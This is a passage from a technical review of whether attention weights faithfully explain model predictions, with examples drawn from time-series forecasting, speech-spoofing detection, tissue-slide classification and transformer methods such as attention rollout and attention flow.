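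The paper reports the weights across a whole test set instead of explaining single forecasts. For grocery sales, past sales had the highest median weight among the past inputs, at 0.324. The median weight for the day of the week was only 0.007, even though the attention over time steps showed a weekly pattern. The model may get the weekly cycle from the sales figures themselves, in which case the low weight would mean that the weekday variable is redundant, not that weekdays don't matter for sales.

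### Why the attention heads share their values

In a standard transformer, each head computes its own attention weights and multiplies them by its own value vectors. Averaging the weights over heads can therefore be misleading. Suppose a forecast uses two heads and two past days, and the output is the average of the heads:

| | Weight on Monday | Weight on Tuesday | Value of either day |
|---|---|---|---|
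| Head 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Monday and Tuesday each have an average weight of 0.5. But Monday contributes (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0)/2 = 1.8 to the output and Tuesday only 0.2, because head 2 adds nothing to it.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer makes all heads use the same value vectors. If Aₕ is the table of weights from head h, V holds the input vectors and W_V is the shared matrix that turns them into values, the combined output of H heads is

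(1/H) Σₕ (Aₕ V W_V) = [(1/H) Σₕ Aₕ] V W_V

The average table in square brackets now directly multiplies the values, so this one table describes the whole layer. The heads can still learn different temporal patterns. According to the paper, the model also has only one attention layer in order to preserve explainability.

Sharing solves the problem of combining heads but leaves two others. First, a recurrent layer processes the series before the attention layer, so the vector at each time step contains information from other steps. Second, some connections carry information around the attention layer, straight to the output, and the attention map cannot show how much of a forecast came through them. In RETAIN, by contrast, everything the model uses from the record passes through the weighted sum.

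Even with this design, the model forecast accurately. Across four datasets, its loss for median forecasts was on average 7% lower than that of the next best model. The paper also tested whether the weights need to respond to the input, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with equal weights. Replacing the attention weights over time with a trained table that is the same for every input raised the loss for 90th-percentile forecasts by more than 6% on average. Doing the same to the variable weights raised it by about 4%. The model therefore uses its changing weights. None of the paper's ablations compared shared with separate values, so they do not show whether sharing reduces accuracy.

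The paper again assesses interpretability by plausibility, showing that the attention weights match what people know about the data. Attention peaks daily in the data on electricity use and road traffic, and in the stock market volatility data it departs from its usual pattern around the 2008 financial crisis.

### Synthetic series with known causes

In real time series, nobody knows for certain which past values caused the next one. In *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021) generated ten datasets from known equations, trained four attention-based forecasters on them, and checked whether the attention weights pointed to the series and time lags in the equations.

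In one dataset of two series, each new value in either series is a weighted sum of the other's values 2, 5 and 9 steps earlier, plus occasional noise. The attention for each series should therefore fall on the other.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Source according to the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| IMV-LSTM | 0.00024 | The other series, with low confidence |
| seq2graph | 0.00032 | Mostly the first series, for both |
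| TCDF | 0.002 | A single series for both, which varied between runs |

The fourth model, DA-RNN, predicted this dataset about as well as IMV-LSTM. Its attention covers only the other series, and this dataset has just one, so that series always gets a weight of 1.

Some of the weights carried almost no information. In a dataset of five series that each depend only on their own past, seq2graph gave every series an average weight between 0.18 and 0.22, where equal weights would be 0.20. DA-RNN's weights were also nearly equal in a dataset where one series generates all the others. The weights over time were unreliable too. In the three models with recurrent layers, they tended to be larger near the beginning or end of the time window, whatever lags the equations used.

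IMV-LSTM was the only model whose weights identified the right series in most datasets. It keeps a separate part of its recurrent state for each variable, so information from different variables does not mix before the attention layer. Its success supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing, although the four models differ in many other ways. IMV-LSTM still failed on a dataset in which two of the four series switch between sources depending on the value of another series. For those two, it assigned its attention to their own past values.

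Barić and colleagues conclude that models can predict well without giving a correct interpretation. This matters for discovering causes from attention weights, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the equations describe the data and not the model. When two series generate each other, the first series' own past also helps to predict it, through the second. If a model relied on this indirect route and its attention fell on the first series, the attention would be faithful, but the benchmark would count it as wrong.

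Another of their datasets shows how easily this can happen. It contains two series that follow the logistic map, a simple equation whose behavior depends on one parameter, and a third series that averages earlier values of those two. With a low parameter, all the series settle at a constant value. IMV-LSTM's error was practically zero in this case, but its weights were completely wrong. Any of the series predicts a constant equally well, so training can reduce the error without making the model use the right one. With a parameter that makes the series chaotic, the weights became correct for the two original series but not for the third.

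### CVTA and its masking test

*CVTA* forecasts clinical measurements that hospital staff take at irregular times. For each variable, the model stores the latest value, its recent slope, the time since the last measurement and whether the value and slope exist at all. One attention layer combines the latest values of all variables, and another combines the slopes. The forecast is

forecast = latest value + correction from the values + correction from the slopes

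In the masking test described earlier, which adapts Serrano and Smith's method, masking the three most attended variables raised the model's mean squared error by 0.0417. Its normal error on that dataset is about 0.0023, so the error grew roughly nineteenfold. The increase varied widely. For blood oxygen saturation, the error rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996, but for the liver enzyme ALT it rose only from 0.0025 to 0.0036.

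This is good evidence that the forecasts depend on the heavily weighted variables as a group. But the comparison with the least attended variables is easy to pass. In one of the paper's examples, a forecast of creatinine (a marker of kidney function), the top three weights add up to 0.91. Masking them and rescaling the rest makes every other weight about 11 times larger, while masking three tiny weights barely changes the others. A stronger test would compare the attention ranking with another importance measure, as Serrano and Smith did with gradients.

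The weights in *CVTA* depend on which variable the model is forecasting, how long ago staff measured each variable, and whether staff have measured it at all. They do not depend on the measured values, which also limits what they can explain. Because a different lab result would leave the weights unchanged, the complication in RETAIN's formula does not arise for that kind of change.

It also undermines one way of reading the attention map. The paper examines a patient whose lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, had reached 16.96 mmol/L. The highest weight, 0.22, was on bicarbonate, which the paper links to how the body buffers acid when lactate builds up. But a patient with normal lactate and the same measurement times would get the same weights. The weights may show that bicarbonate is generally useful for forecasting lactate, but they are not a response to this patient's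 high lactate.

Lactate itself had a weight of 0.17, which understates its role because the latest lactate value bypasses attention. That value made up 16.96 of the model's forecast of 21.33, and the attention layers added only the corrections of +4.13 and +0.24. The true value was 22.42.

### One attention map, two kinds of fake speech

The faithfulness of an attention map can also depend on the data, even when the model stays the same. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, tested a detector that distinguishes genuine speech from synthetic speech and from recordings of real people played back through a loudspeaker.

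The detector combines a large pretrained speech network with 152 acoustic measurements chosen by experts. The measurements form six groups, and each group attends to 13 layers of the speech network. This produces a map with six rows and 13 columns, which appears to show which layers contain supporting evidence for each kind of acoustic cue. The final classifier receives the output of this attention step and a plain average of the 13 layers.

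Won removed one layer at a time from the attention step, leaving the plain average intact, and recorded how much the detector's error rate rose. If the map is faithful, removing the most attended layers should do the most damage. Across the 13 layers, the rank correlation between attention and damage was:

- 0.62 for replayed speech (p = 0.03)
- −0.28 for synthetic speech (p = 0.35)

The map looked equally trustworthy in both cases. When Won recomputed it from random resamples of the recordings, the versions had an average correlation of 0.99 with each other, so a stable map can still fail a test of faithfulness.

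Another experiment suggests why the results differ. Won removed the whole attention output, leaving the classifier only the plain average. The error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed speech but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech. The attention step evidently helps the detector recognize the traces of a loudspeaker and a room, but not a synthetic voice. An attention map is therefore unlikely to explain the detector's decisions about synthetic speech.

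The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only thirteen layers. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.88 for replayed speech and from −0.73 to 0.34 for synthetic speech, so the map could be only weakly faithful for replayed speech and moderately faithful for synthetic speech. Neighboring layers also carry similar information, so when one is removed, the rest can partly make up for it. Won notes that the test may therefore not have been sensitive enough to detect faithfulness for synthetic speech, and proposes removing neighboring layers in blocks to find out.

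## Tissue slides: attention over thousands of image patches

Pathologists diagnose many cancers by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. A scanner can turn such a slice into an image of billions of pixels, which is too large for an ordinary image classifier, so developers cut the image into small square patches, often more than 10,000 per slide. Each slide usually has only one label, such as "cancer" or the result of a genetic test. Marking the patches that justify the label would take pathologists a lot of time, and for many genetic labels they would not know what to mark.

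Multiple instance learning can train on data like this by treating each slide as a labeled bag of unlabeled patches. The standard version assumes that each patch has a hidden label and that a slide is positive if at least one patch is. This assumption suits tumor detection, where one patch of tumor is enough, better than it suits genetic labels. A mutation may change the tumor and the tissue around it, so a model may need to weigh both.

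### From patches to one prediction

Earlier models of this kind either scored each patch and combined the scores, for example by taking the highest, or averaged the patch vectors and classified the average. The first type could show the user a score for every patch, but the scores were often inaccurate because the models had no patch labels to train on. The second type usually predicted the slide label better but gave no patch scores.

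Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced the plain average with an attention-weighted one. Their model is the four-step classifier from the first section, with patches instead of words and no query. An encoder turns each patch k into a vector hₖ, and a small network with learned parameters w and V gives it a raw score:

eₖ = wᵀ tanh(Vhₖ)

The softmax turns the raw scores into attention weights αₖ, and an output layer classifies the weighted sum Σₖ αₖhₖ. The order of the patches does not affect the result.

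Ilse and colleagues were concerned that tanh is almost a straight line for inputs between −1 and 1, which could limit the patterns the scoring network can learn. They therefore added a gate with its own parameters U:

eₖ = wᵀ (tanh(Vhₖ) ⊙ sigm(Uhₖ))

The function sigm returns numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If one entry of the tanh part is 0.8 and its gate is 0.1, only 0.08 goes into the raw score. The gate depends on the patch, so the network can use a feature in some patches and ignore it in others.

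The model was tested on two small collections of tissue images, 58 for breast cancer and 100 for colon cancer. A colon image counted as positive if it contained at least one epithelial cell, the cell type in which colon cancer starts.

| How the model combines patches | Breast, accuracy | Breast, AUC | Colon, accuracy | Colon, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest patch score | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.842 | 0.914 |
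| Plain average of vectors | 0.741 | 0.796 | 0.860 | 0.940 |
| Attention | 0.745 | 0.775 | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| Gated attention | 0.755 | 0.799 | 0.898 | 0.968 |

The plain average gives every patch the same weight, so this table contains the comparison that Wiegreffe and Pinter later made for text. Attention clearly helped on the colon images, but it made almost no difference on the breast images, given standard errors of about 0.02.

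### From weights to a heatmap

To draw a heatmap, Ilse and colleagues rescaled the weights in each image to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied each patch by its rescaled weight:

α′ₖ = (αₖ − min α) / (max α − min α)

In the colon image that Ilse and colleagues show, the bright patches largely matched the epithelial cells that experts had marked. The encoder processes each patch separately, so each weight belongs to the patch it is displayed on, as in RETAIN. They wrote that attention can serve as a "proxy" for patch scores, though it does not provide them as a patch classifier does.

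Rescaling can mislead when there are thousands of patches. If 20 of a slide's 10,000 patches have a weight of 0.005 each, the heatmap shows 20 bright spots on a nearly black background, but the dark area holds 90% of the total weight. Rescaling also exaggerates tiny differences. If all the weights lie between 0.00009 and 0.00011, the model is taking nearly a plain average of the patches, but the heatmap still runs from black to full brightness.

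*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) describes two main uses for these heatmaps. Researchers use them to confirm that a model relies on diseased tissue and not on stains or scanning artifacts, and to discover tissue patterns that nobody had linked to a disease before. Both uses require a faithful map, and discovery is especially risky because there is no established knowledge to check the map against.

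Experts disagree about how much clinics need explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 37 experts that rated performance and generalizability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability as only recommended. Innani and colleagues think explanations matter most in high-stakes decisions and during early adoption.

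### Planting false clues in slides

If a hospital's staff tend to draw pen marks on slides with cancer, a model can learn to look for ink. Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, tested whether attention maps would expose such a model. They used CAMELYON16, a public set of 399 lymph node slides with and without metastases (tumors that have spread from the breast). The procedure was:

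1. Alter some patches in the slides with metastases, but none in the healthy slides. The alteration is the words "Clever Hans", a blur or a red pen mark.
2. Train an attention model on the altered data.
3. Run the model on each test slide with and without the alteration, and keep only the slides where the prediction changes.
4. Check whether the altered patches are among the 20% with the highest attention weights.

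The third step is a strength of the design, because in the remaining slides the planted clue demonstrably made the difference.

Albuquerque and colleagues used two measures. The first, confounder robustness, is the share of slides in which altered patches are more common among the top 20% than in the slide as a whole. The second is the correlation between a slide's attention weights before and after the alteration, which should fall if attention moves to the altered patches.

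As the researchers altered more patches or more slides, the classifiers generally became more accurate, which confirms that they were using the clue. Confounder robustness rose and the correlation fell, as they should. But the maps were less reliable when the clue was rare. When only a few slides contained it, confounder robustness rose much more for the text than for blur or pen marks. Blur gave unusually low correlations, possibly because the encoder extracts little useful information from a blurred patch and the weights become erratic.

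Confounder robustness is also an easy test to pass. If half of a slide's 1,000 patches are altered, the slide passes if 101 of the 200 most attended patches are altered. A pathologist viewing that map would see almost as many bright patches without ink as with it.

This study supports using attention maps to look for common, conspicuous artifacts, but not treating a clean-looking map as proof that a model ignores them. Because every planted clue pointed towards metastasis, the study could not test whether a map separates evidence for a label from evidence against it.

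### No sign and no class

An attention map cannot make that separation, for the same reason as in the headline example. With a linear output layer, the slide's score is again a weighted average of patch scores, S = Σₖ αₖsₖ, where patch k has score sₖ = θ·hₖ + b and b is a constant.

For example, a model might use a slide with only three patches to predict whether a tumor is infected with human papillomavirus (HPV). A positive score means "infected".

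| Patch | Attention weight | Patch score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The slide's score is 1.2, so the prediction is "infected". Patch A is the brightest on the heatmap, but it is the only patch that counts against the prediction.

Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) describe a real case of this kind in *xMIL*. Their model wrongly classified a head and neck tumor as HPV-negative. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives signed scores, showed evidence for infection along the tumor's border and stronger evidence against it inside the tumor. A pathologist found many immune cells at the border, a known sign of HPV. The attention map did not separate the two regions or explain the negative prediction.

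Attention weights are also the same for every class, so if a model distinguishes two types of lung cancer, a patch with a high weight could support either type. The lack of class-specific weights seemed to account for most of attention's poor result in the breast MRI study.

Hense and colleagues measured the effect of the missing sign with bags of 30 handwritten digits. In one task, the digits 4, 6 and 8 counted for the label and 5, 7 and 9 counted against it. The label was positive if a bag contained more different digits of the first kind than of the second. They then scored each explanation by how well it ranked supporting digits first and opposing digits last, with 1 as a perfect score. For the attention model, the results were:

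- 0.42 for random scores
- 0.45 for attention
- 0.91 for relevance propagation
- 0.93 for integrated gradients

The model was accurate, with an AUC of 0.97. Attention scored poorly because the measure requires opposing digits to be ranked last, so even weights that pick out every relevant digit do badly. The low score shows that the attention map doesn't distinguish supporting digits from opposing ones, but it does not show that the model attended to the wrong digits.

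### Patch flipping and symmetric relevance gain

Real slides have no such answer key, so Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues use a removal test called patch flipping. They rank a slide's patches by an explanation's scores and divide them into 100 equal groups. They then remove the groups one after another and run the model on whatever is left. They do this twice, once starting with the most relevant patches and once starting with the least relevant. If f(Xₘ) is the output after m groups are gone, the area under each curve is

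area = (1/100) Σₘ f(Xₘ), with m running from 0 to 100

The symmetric relevance gain is the area when the least relevant patches are removed first, minus the area when the most relevant are removed first. Removing the least relevant patches first produces the same sequence of partial slides, in reverse, as adding the most relevant patches first to an empty slide. The gain therefore equals the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is the score Møller and colleagues used for photographs. A larger gain is better.

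When a patch is removed from the three-patch slide, the slide's score becomes the weighted average of the remaining patch scores. Without patch A, for example, the score is (1.2 + 0.4)/0.5 = 3.2. In the table, the empty slide has an assumed score of 0. The area is the sum of the four scores divided by three, the number of removals.

| Ranking and order of removal | All patches | One removed | Two removed | None left | Area |
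|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, most relevant first (A, B, C) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.13 |
| Attention, least relevant first (C, B, A) | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Contribution, most relevant first (B, C, A) | 1.2 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Contribution, least relevant first (A, C, B) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0 | 2.80 |

Attention has a gain of −1.67, while contribution has a gain of 2.67. Attention's gain is negative because removing the patch it ranks highest makes the model more confident.

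Both curves include the outputs for the full and the empty slide, so these outputs cancel out. This helps because the researchers have to represent the empty slide with an array of zeros, which is not a real input.

### Sixty settings, six methods

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ran this test on ten datasets. Four involve classification, including tumor detection in CAMELYON16, lung cancer types, HPV infection and mutations of the gene TP53. Two involve predicting a number, and four involve predicting survival. For each dataset they used two patch encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2, which other groups had already trained on very large slide collections. They combined each encoder with three kinds of slide model:

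- the attention model of Ilse and colleagues
- a transformer, in which patches attend to each other
- a model based on Mamba, which processes the patches as a sequence before an attention layer combines them

This makes 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 settings. In each, the researchers compared six explanation methods and a random ranking. One method, single-patch prediction, runs the model on one patch at a time and uses the output as that patch's score. The other five are relevance propagation, integrated gradients, attention, the gradient multiplied by the input, and the squared gradient. For every slide, they ranked the seven from best (1) to worst (7) by symmetric relevance gain and averaged the ranks.

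| Method | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| Single-patch prediction | 1.8 |
| Relevance propagation | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.8 |
| Attention and the two simple gradient methods | 4.4 to 5.9 |

The seven ranks always average 4, so attention and the simple gradient methods were in the lower half, together with the random ranking. The top three methods did much better than the rest in nearly every setting. The best method depended mainly on the slide model. Single-patch prediction was best for the attention and Mamba models, and relevance propagation for transformers.

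Attention was more competitive in classification. In two of the 60 settings, both on CAMELYON16, its gain did not differ significantly from that of integrated gradients. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues attribute this to simpler tasks. It probably also matters less in tumor detection that attention weights have no positive or negative sign, because most of the decisive evidence points the same way. A survival model has to weigh evidence of an aggressive tumor against evidence of a strong immune response, and an attention map shows both in the same color.

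The earlier study by Hense and colleagues shows the same pattern in more detail. It used an older encoder and removed patches only in order from most to least relevant, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

| Model and dataset | Random | Attention | Single patch | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model, CAMELYON16 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Attention model, lung cancer type | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
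| Attention model, HPV | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Attention model, TP53 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Transformer, CAMELYON16 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Transformer, lung cancer type | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, HPV | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Transformer, TP53 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

For the attention model on CAMELYON16, attention was close to both single-patch prediction and relevance propagation. In every other case it fell far short of relevance propagation, though it beat single-patch prediction for the transformer on TP53. On HPV it was little better than random.

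Both studies tested attention from standard slide models. Their results do not apply to models that other researchers have redesigned or retrained to give more faithful maps.

When the attention model has a linear output layer, producing a better map takes almost no extra work. A developer can apply the output layer to each patch vector to get the patch score sₖ, multiply it by the attention weight and display the signed contribution. The score sₖ is the same value that single-patch prediction returns, before the final conversion to a probability.

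### Is a slide with missing patches a natural input?

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removal tests on slides avoid the usual problem of unfamiliar inputs. Their models accept any number of patches, so a researcher can leave some out without replacing them.

Part of this claim is well supported. The researchers trained their models on random samples of 2,048 patches per slide and tested them on all patches, so the models had learned from incomplete slides. In the table above, random removal left the area at 0.94 or higher in seven of eight cases. The predictions evidently held up when most patches were removed at random.

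But patch flipping removes patches in order of relevance, which can leave a bag with only tumor or with no tumor at all. A random sample would contain roughly the same mix of tumor, connective tissue and immune cells as the whole slide. Some of the bags that patch flipping produces may not resemble any slide in the training data.

The bags also become very small as patches are removed. The slides in the 2024 study averaged 10,454 patches. At that size, a bag is smaller than a training sample once about 80% of its patches are gone, and it has only about 105 left just before the end. Both removal orders go through the same bag sizes, so subtracting one area from the other should cancel much of the effect of size, but it does not cancel the effect of an unusual mix of tissue.

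The misclassified HPV slide suggests that small bags can be a problem for transformers. The model gave the whole slide a score close to 0, but gave every patch on its own a score between 0.95 and 0.97. Hense and colleagues saw this in various slides and concluded that single patches without context may not be informative for this task. This could not happen in an attention model with a linear output layer, because a weighted average cannot be lower than all the numbers it averages. The transformer may need context to judge a patch, but nearly identical scores for very different patches look more like a default response to an unfamiliar input.

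Researchers could test this by adapting Hase and colleagues' approach for text, training slide models on bags that lack whole types of tissue. If the ranking of the explanation methods stayed the same, the claim would be much stronger.

### Does the test favor methods that resemble it?

Single-patch prediction, which won the benchmark, resembles the patch-flipping test because both run the model on part of a slide. For the attention model with a linear output layer, part of the method's advantage is arithmetic. The slide's score is a weighted average of the patch scores, so removing the highest-scoring patch can never raise it, and removing the lowest-scoring patch can never lower it. This guarantees that neither curve moves in the wrong direction, and no other method in the comparison has that guarantee.

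This makes the small lead of single-patch prediction over relevance propagation hard to interpret, but it does not explain why attention did so badly. Relevance propagation removes no patches, yet it came a close second overall and did best on transformers, where the arithmetic above does not apply.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also tested heatmaps without removing patches. They trained a transformer to predict a gene's total activity in a region of breast tissue, then compared its heatmaps with measurements of where in the tissue the gene was active. The model was never given those local measurements. For the gene FASN, heatmaps from the three best methods had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of four slides. Attention heatmaps had consistently lower correlations for both genes tested.

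This check covers only four slides from four patients, and it compares the maps with biological measurements, not with the model's own computation. A model could predict a gene's activity from neighboring tissue, and a faithful map would then differ from the measurements. Still, the check's result agrees with the removal test's, and the two tests have different weaknesses.

### Editing tissue instead of removing it

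A more recent experiment is more favorable to attention. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) changes the tissue in selected patches and tests whether the slide model's prediction changes. An image generator redraws each patch with features of another class, such as the crowded, irregular glands of colon cancer. The encoder then processes the new patches, and the same slide model makes a new prediction. In a blinded review, pathologists judged the edited image closer to the intended class than the original in 58 of 60 assessments.

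Qin and colleagues use the model's attention weights to decide which patches to edit. They tested nine changes of class, such as from normal to tumor or from HPV-negative to HPV-positive. In all nine, editing the most attended patches shifted the prediction at least as much as editing the same number of random patches. The advantage was largest from HPV-negative to HPV-positive. For colon slides, editing about 50 patches raised the average predicted probability of a tumor from 0.02 to 0.72.

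These results are compatible with the benchmark because the two experiments measure different things. If an edit raises the score of patch k by δ and the weights stay the same, the slide's score rises by αₖδ. In the three-patch example, raising a patch's score by 1 raises the slide's score by 0.5 for patch A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Attention therefore ranks the patches correctly by how much changing each one's score would change the slide's score, even though patch A currently counts against the prediction. Patch flipping measures what each patch contributes now, which depends on its score as well as its weight.

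Real edits also change the attention weights, so the match is only approximate. Random patches are again a weak comparison, and Qin and colleagues did not select patches by relevance propagation or another signed method. In their colon example, the most attended patches were also rich in glands, where the generator could draw a convincing tumor. Random patches often fell on tissue with few glands to alter. Part of attention's advantage may come from where the generator works well rather than from how the slide model uses its weights.

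## Transformers: making one map from many layers and heads

The slide model of Ilse and colleagues has one attention layer, so each patch has one weight and a heatmap can show it directly. BERT-base, a widely studied text transformer, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and every head computes a weight for every pair of tokens. For a passage of 122 tokens, that makes more than two million weights. Showing a user one map requires combining them, and the method affects which words look important.

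### Why the last layer is not enough

Transformer classifiers often add a classification token to the input and predict the label from that token's vector in the last layer. The obvious map shows this token's attention in the last layer. But each earlier layer has already mixed information between positions, so the vector at "Film" may consist largely of information from other words. Jain and Wallace's suspicion about recurrent encoders therefore applies at every layer of a transformer.

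Information can also skip attention. Each attention layer adds its output to its input (a residual connection), so a token's vector passes on to the next layer even if the token gives itself no attention weight. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately, and the attention weights don't reflect this transformation.

Each head multiplies its weights by different vectors, so averaging the weights over heads can also be misleading, as the forecasting example with Monday and Tuesday showed.

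### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace attention back to the input using only the weights. They average the heads in each layer l to get one table Aₗ, in which row i shows how token i distributes its attention. To allow for the residual connection, they average this table with the identity matrix I, which represents every token passing on its own vector:

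Âₗ = 0.5 Aₗ + 0.5 I

They then multiply the tables of all L layers:

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

The entry in row i and column j of R is the share of token i's final vector that rollout assigns to input token j.

Take a transformer with two layers and two tokens, where

A₁ = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.5, 0.5]] and A₂ = [[0.2, 0.8], [0.5, 0.5]]

Averaging with the identity gives

Â₁ = [[0.95, 0.05], [0.25, 0.75]] and Â₂ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.25, 0.75]]

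Multiplying the tables is the same as following every path from a final vector back to the input, multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the paths that end at the same token. For the first token, there are four paths:

| Final vector | Middle layer | Input | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | Token 1 | Token 1 | 0.6 × 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 1 | 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.10 |
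| Token 1 | Token 1 | Token 2 | 0.6 × 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 2 | 0.4 × 0.75 | 0.30 |

Rollout assigns 0.67 to token 1 and 0.33 to token 2, although the last layer's weights are 0.2 for token 1 and 0.8 for token 2. The residual connection accounts for part of the reversal. The rest comes from mixing, since a quarter of token 2's vector in the middle layer comes from token 1.

The equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption. Token 1 would get 0.91 if the residual connection carried 90% of the information in each layer, and 0.58 if it carried none. In a real model, the split depends on the sizes of the two vectors that the layer adds together, which rollout does not measure. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses terms such as "information flow" only for what the rollout tables encode, not for how the model's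 vectors change.

Some versions of the formula differ but give the same ranking. *GMAR* (2025), which presents a gradient-driven variant for vision transformers, writes rollout with Aₗ + I instead of the average. This doubles every table, so all the final scores increase by the same factor.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. For each input token, an algorithm finds the largest amount that can flow between that token and the final vector without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies all the weights along the path.

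In the example, the flow to token 1 is 0.6 through the first path and 0.25 through the second, or 0.85 in total. The flow to token 2 is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. The two values add up to more than one because the algorithm calculates the flow to each input token separately.

Flow takes much more computation than rollout. Its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a text twice as long takes 16 times as long to explain. *AtMan* (2023), which introduces a rival method, rules out flow for large language models for this reason.

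### Tests of rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They compared each map with gradient importance and with a form of leave-one-out that replaces a word with a placeholder. The table gives the mean Spearman correlations for 2,000 sentences.

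| Map for the classification token | Leave-one-out | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout through all layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow through all layers | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Both methods clearly improve on the last layer's weights. But the first layer's weights do almost as well as rollout, probably because each vector in that layer still represents its own word. On this task, a developer could have shown the first layer's weights and skipped the matrix multiplication that rollout requires.

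The improvement was also small on a more typical model. When DistilBERT classified the sentiment of 100 film review sentences, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Neely and colleagues also found little agreement between rollout and other measures for DistilBERT.

Neither method shows whether a word supports or opposes the prediction, and the attention weights themselves don't either. In a sentence beginning "the article on", both methods gave high scores to the subject "article" and to the later plural "systems", even though "systems" supports the opposite answer.

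In models that generate text, tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so the first tokens collect attention from everything after them. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would favor these tokens unless researchers correct for this. *AtMan* reports poor results for rollout on such models. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method. On images, rollout produced large artifacts at the last two patches. The paper acknowledges that rollout was designed for a different kind of model, so these results are evidence only against applying it to text generators.

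### The size of what each weight carries

Rollout keeps the weights and ignores the vectors they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, brought the vectors back in. The output of one head for token i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is the input vector of token j after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. They propose replacing the weight αᵢⱼ with the length of the whole term, αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖. If a head gives a comma a weight of 0.8 and the comma's vector has a length of 0.5, the comma's score is 0.4. A word with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4 scores 0.8, twice as much.

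This correction showed that BERT's separator token adds little to the output, although earlier researchers had found that heads give it very large weights. The separator marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (rank correlation −0.69), whereas weight and length were almost unrelated for ordinary words (−0.06). This supports the view that a head attends to the separator when it has no useful information to collect.

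Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity. The attention weights had almost no relation to rarity (0.06), so a map of the weights doesn't show this effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues then returned to translation, where people can check the result. They trained five German-to-English transformers, paired each English word with its highest-scored German word, and compared these pairs with alignments made by people. The table shows the average error rates.

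| How the pairs were chosen | Attention weights | Weights times vector length |
|---|---|---|
| Word being written, average over layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Word being written, best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Word just read, average over layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Word just read, best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Including vector length lowered the error rate in every row, bringing it below one standard alignment program's (28.4) but not another's (21.0). Choosing the right layer and the right word mattered even more. In early layers, the decoder attends to the German counterpart of the English word it has just received as input, while in later layers it attends to the German counterpart of the word it is about to output. Averaging all layers mixes these two patterns and produces a map that is wrong most of the time.

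Comparing the scores with human alignments tests whether they make sense as a translation, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A stronger reason to include vector length is that the model adds up the multiplied vectors. But a length has no direction, so it cannot show which label a word supports. Two long vectors can also point in opposite directions and cancel out.

### Adding gradients and relevance

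To show whether a token supports a particular class, a map needs information from the output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf published two ways to add it in 2021, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, summarize both. One multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, and combines the results across layers:

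α × ∂(class score)/∂α

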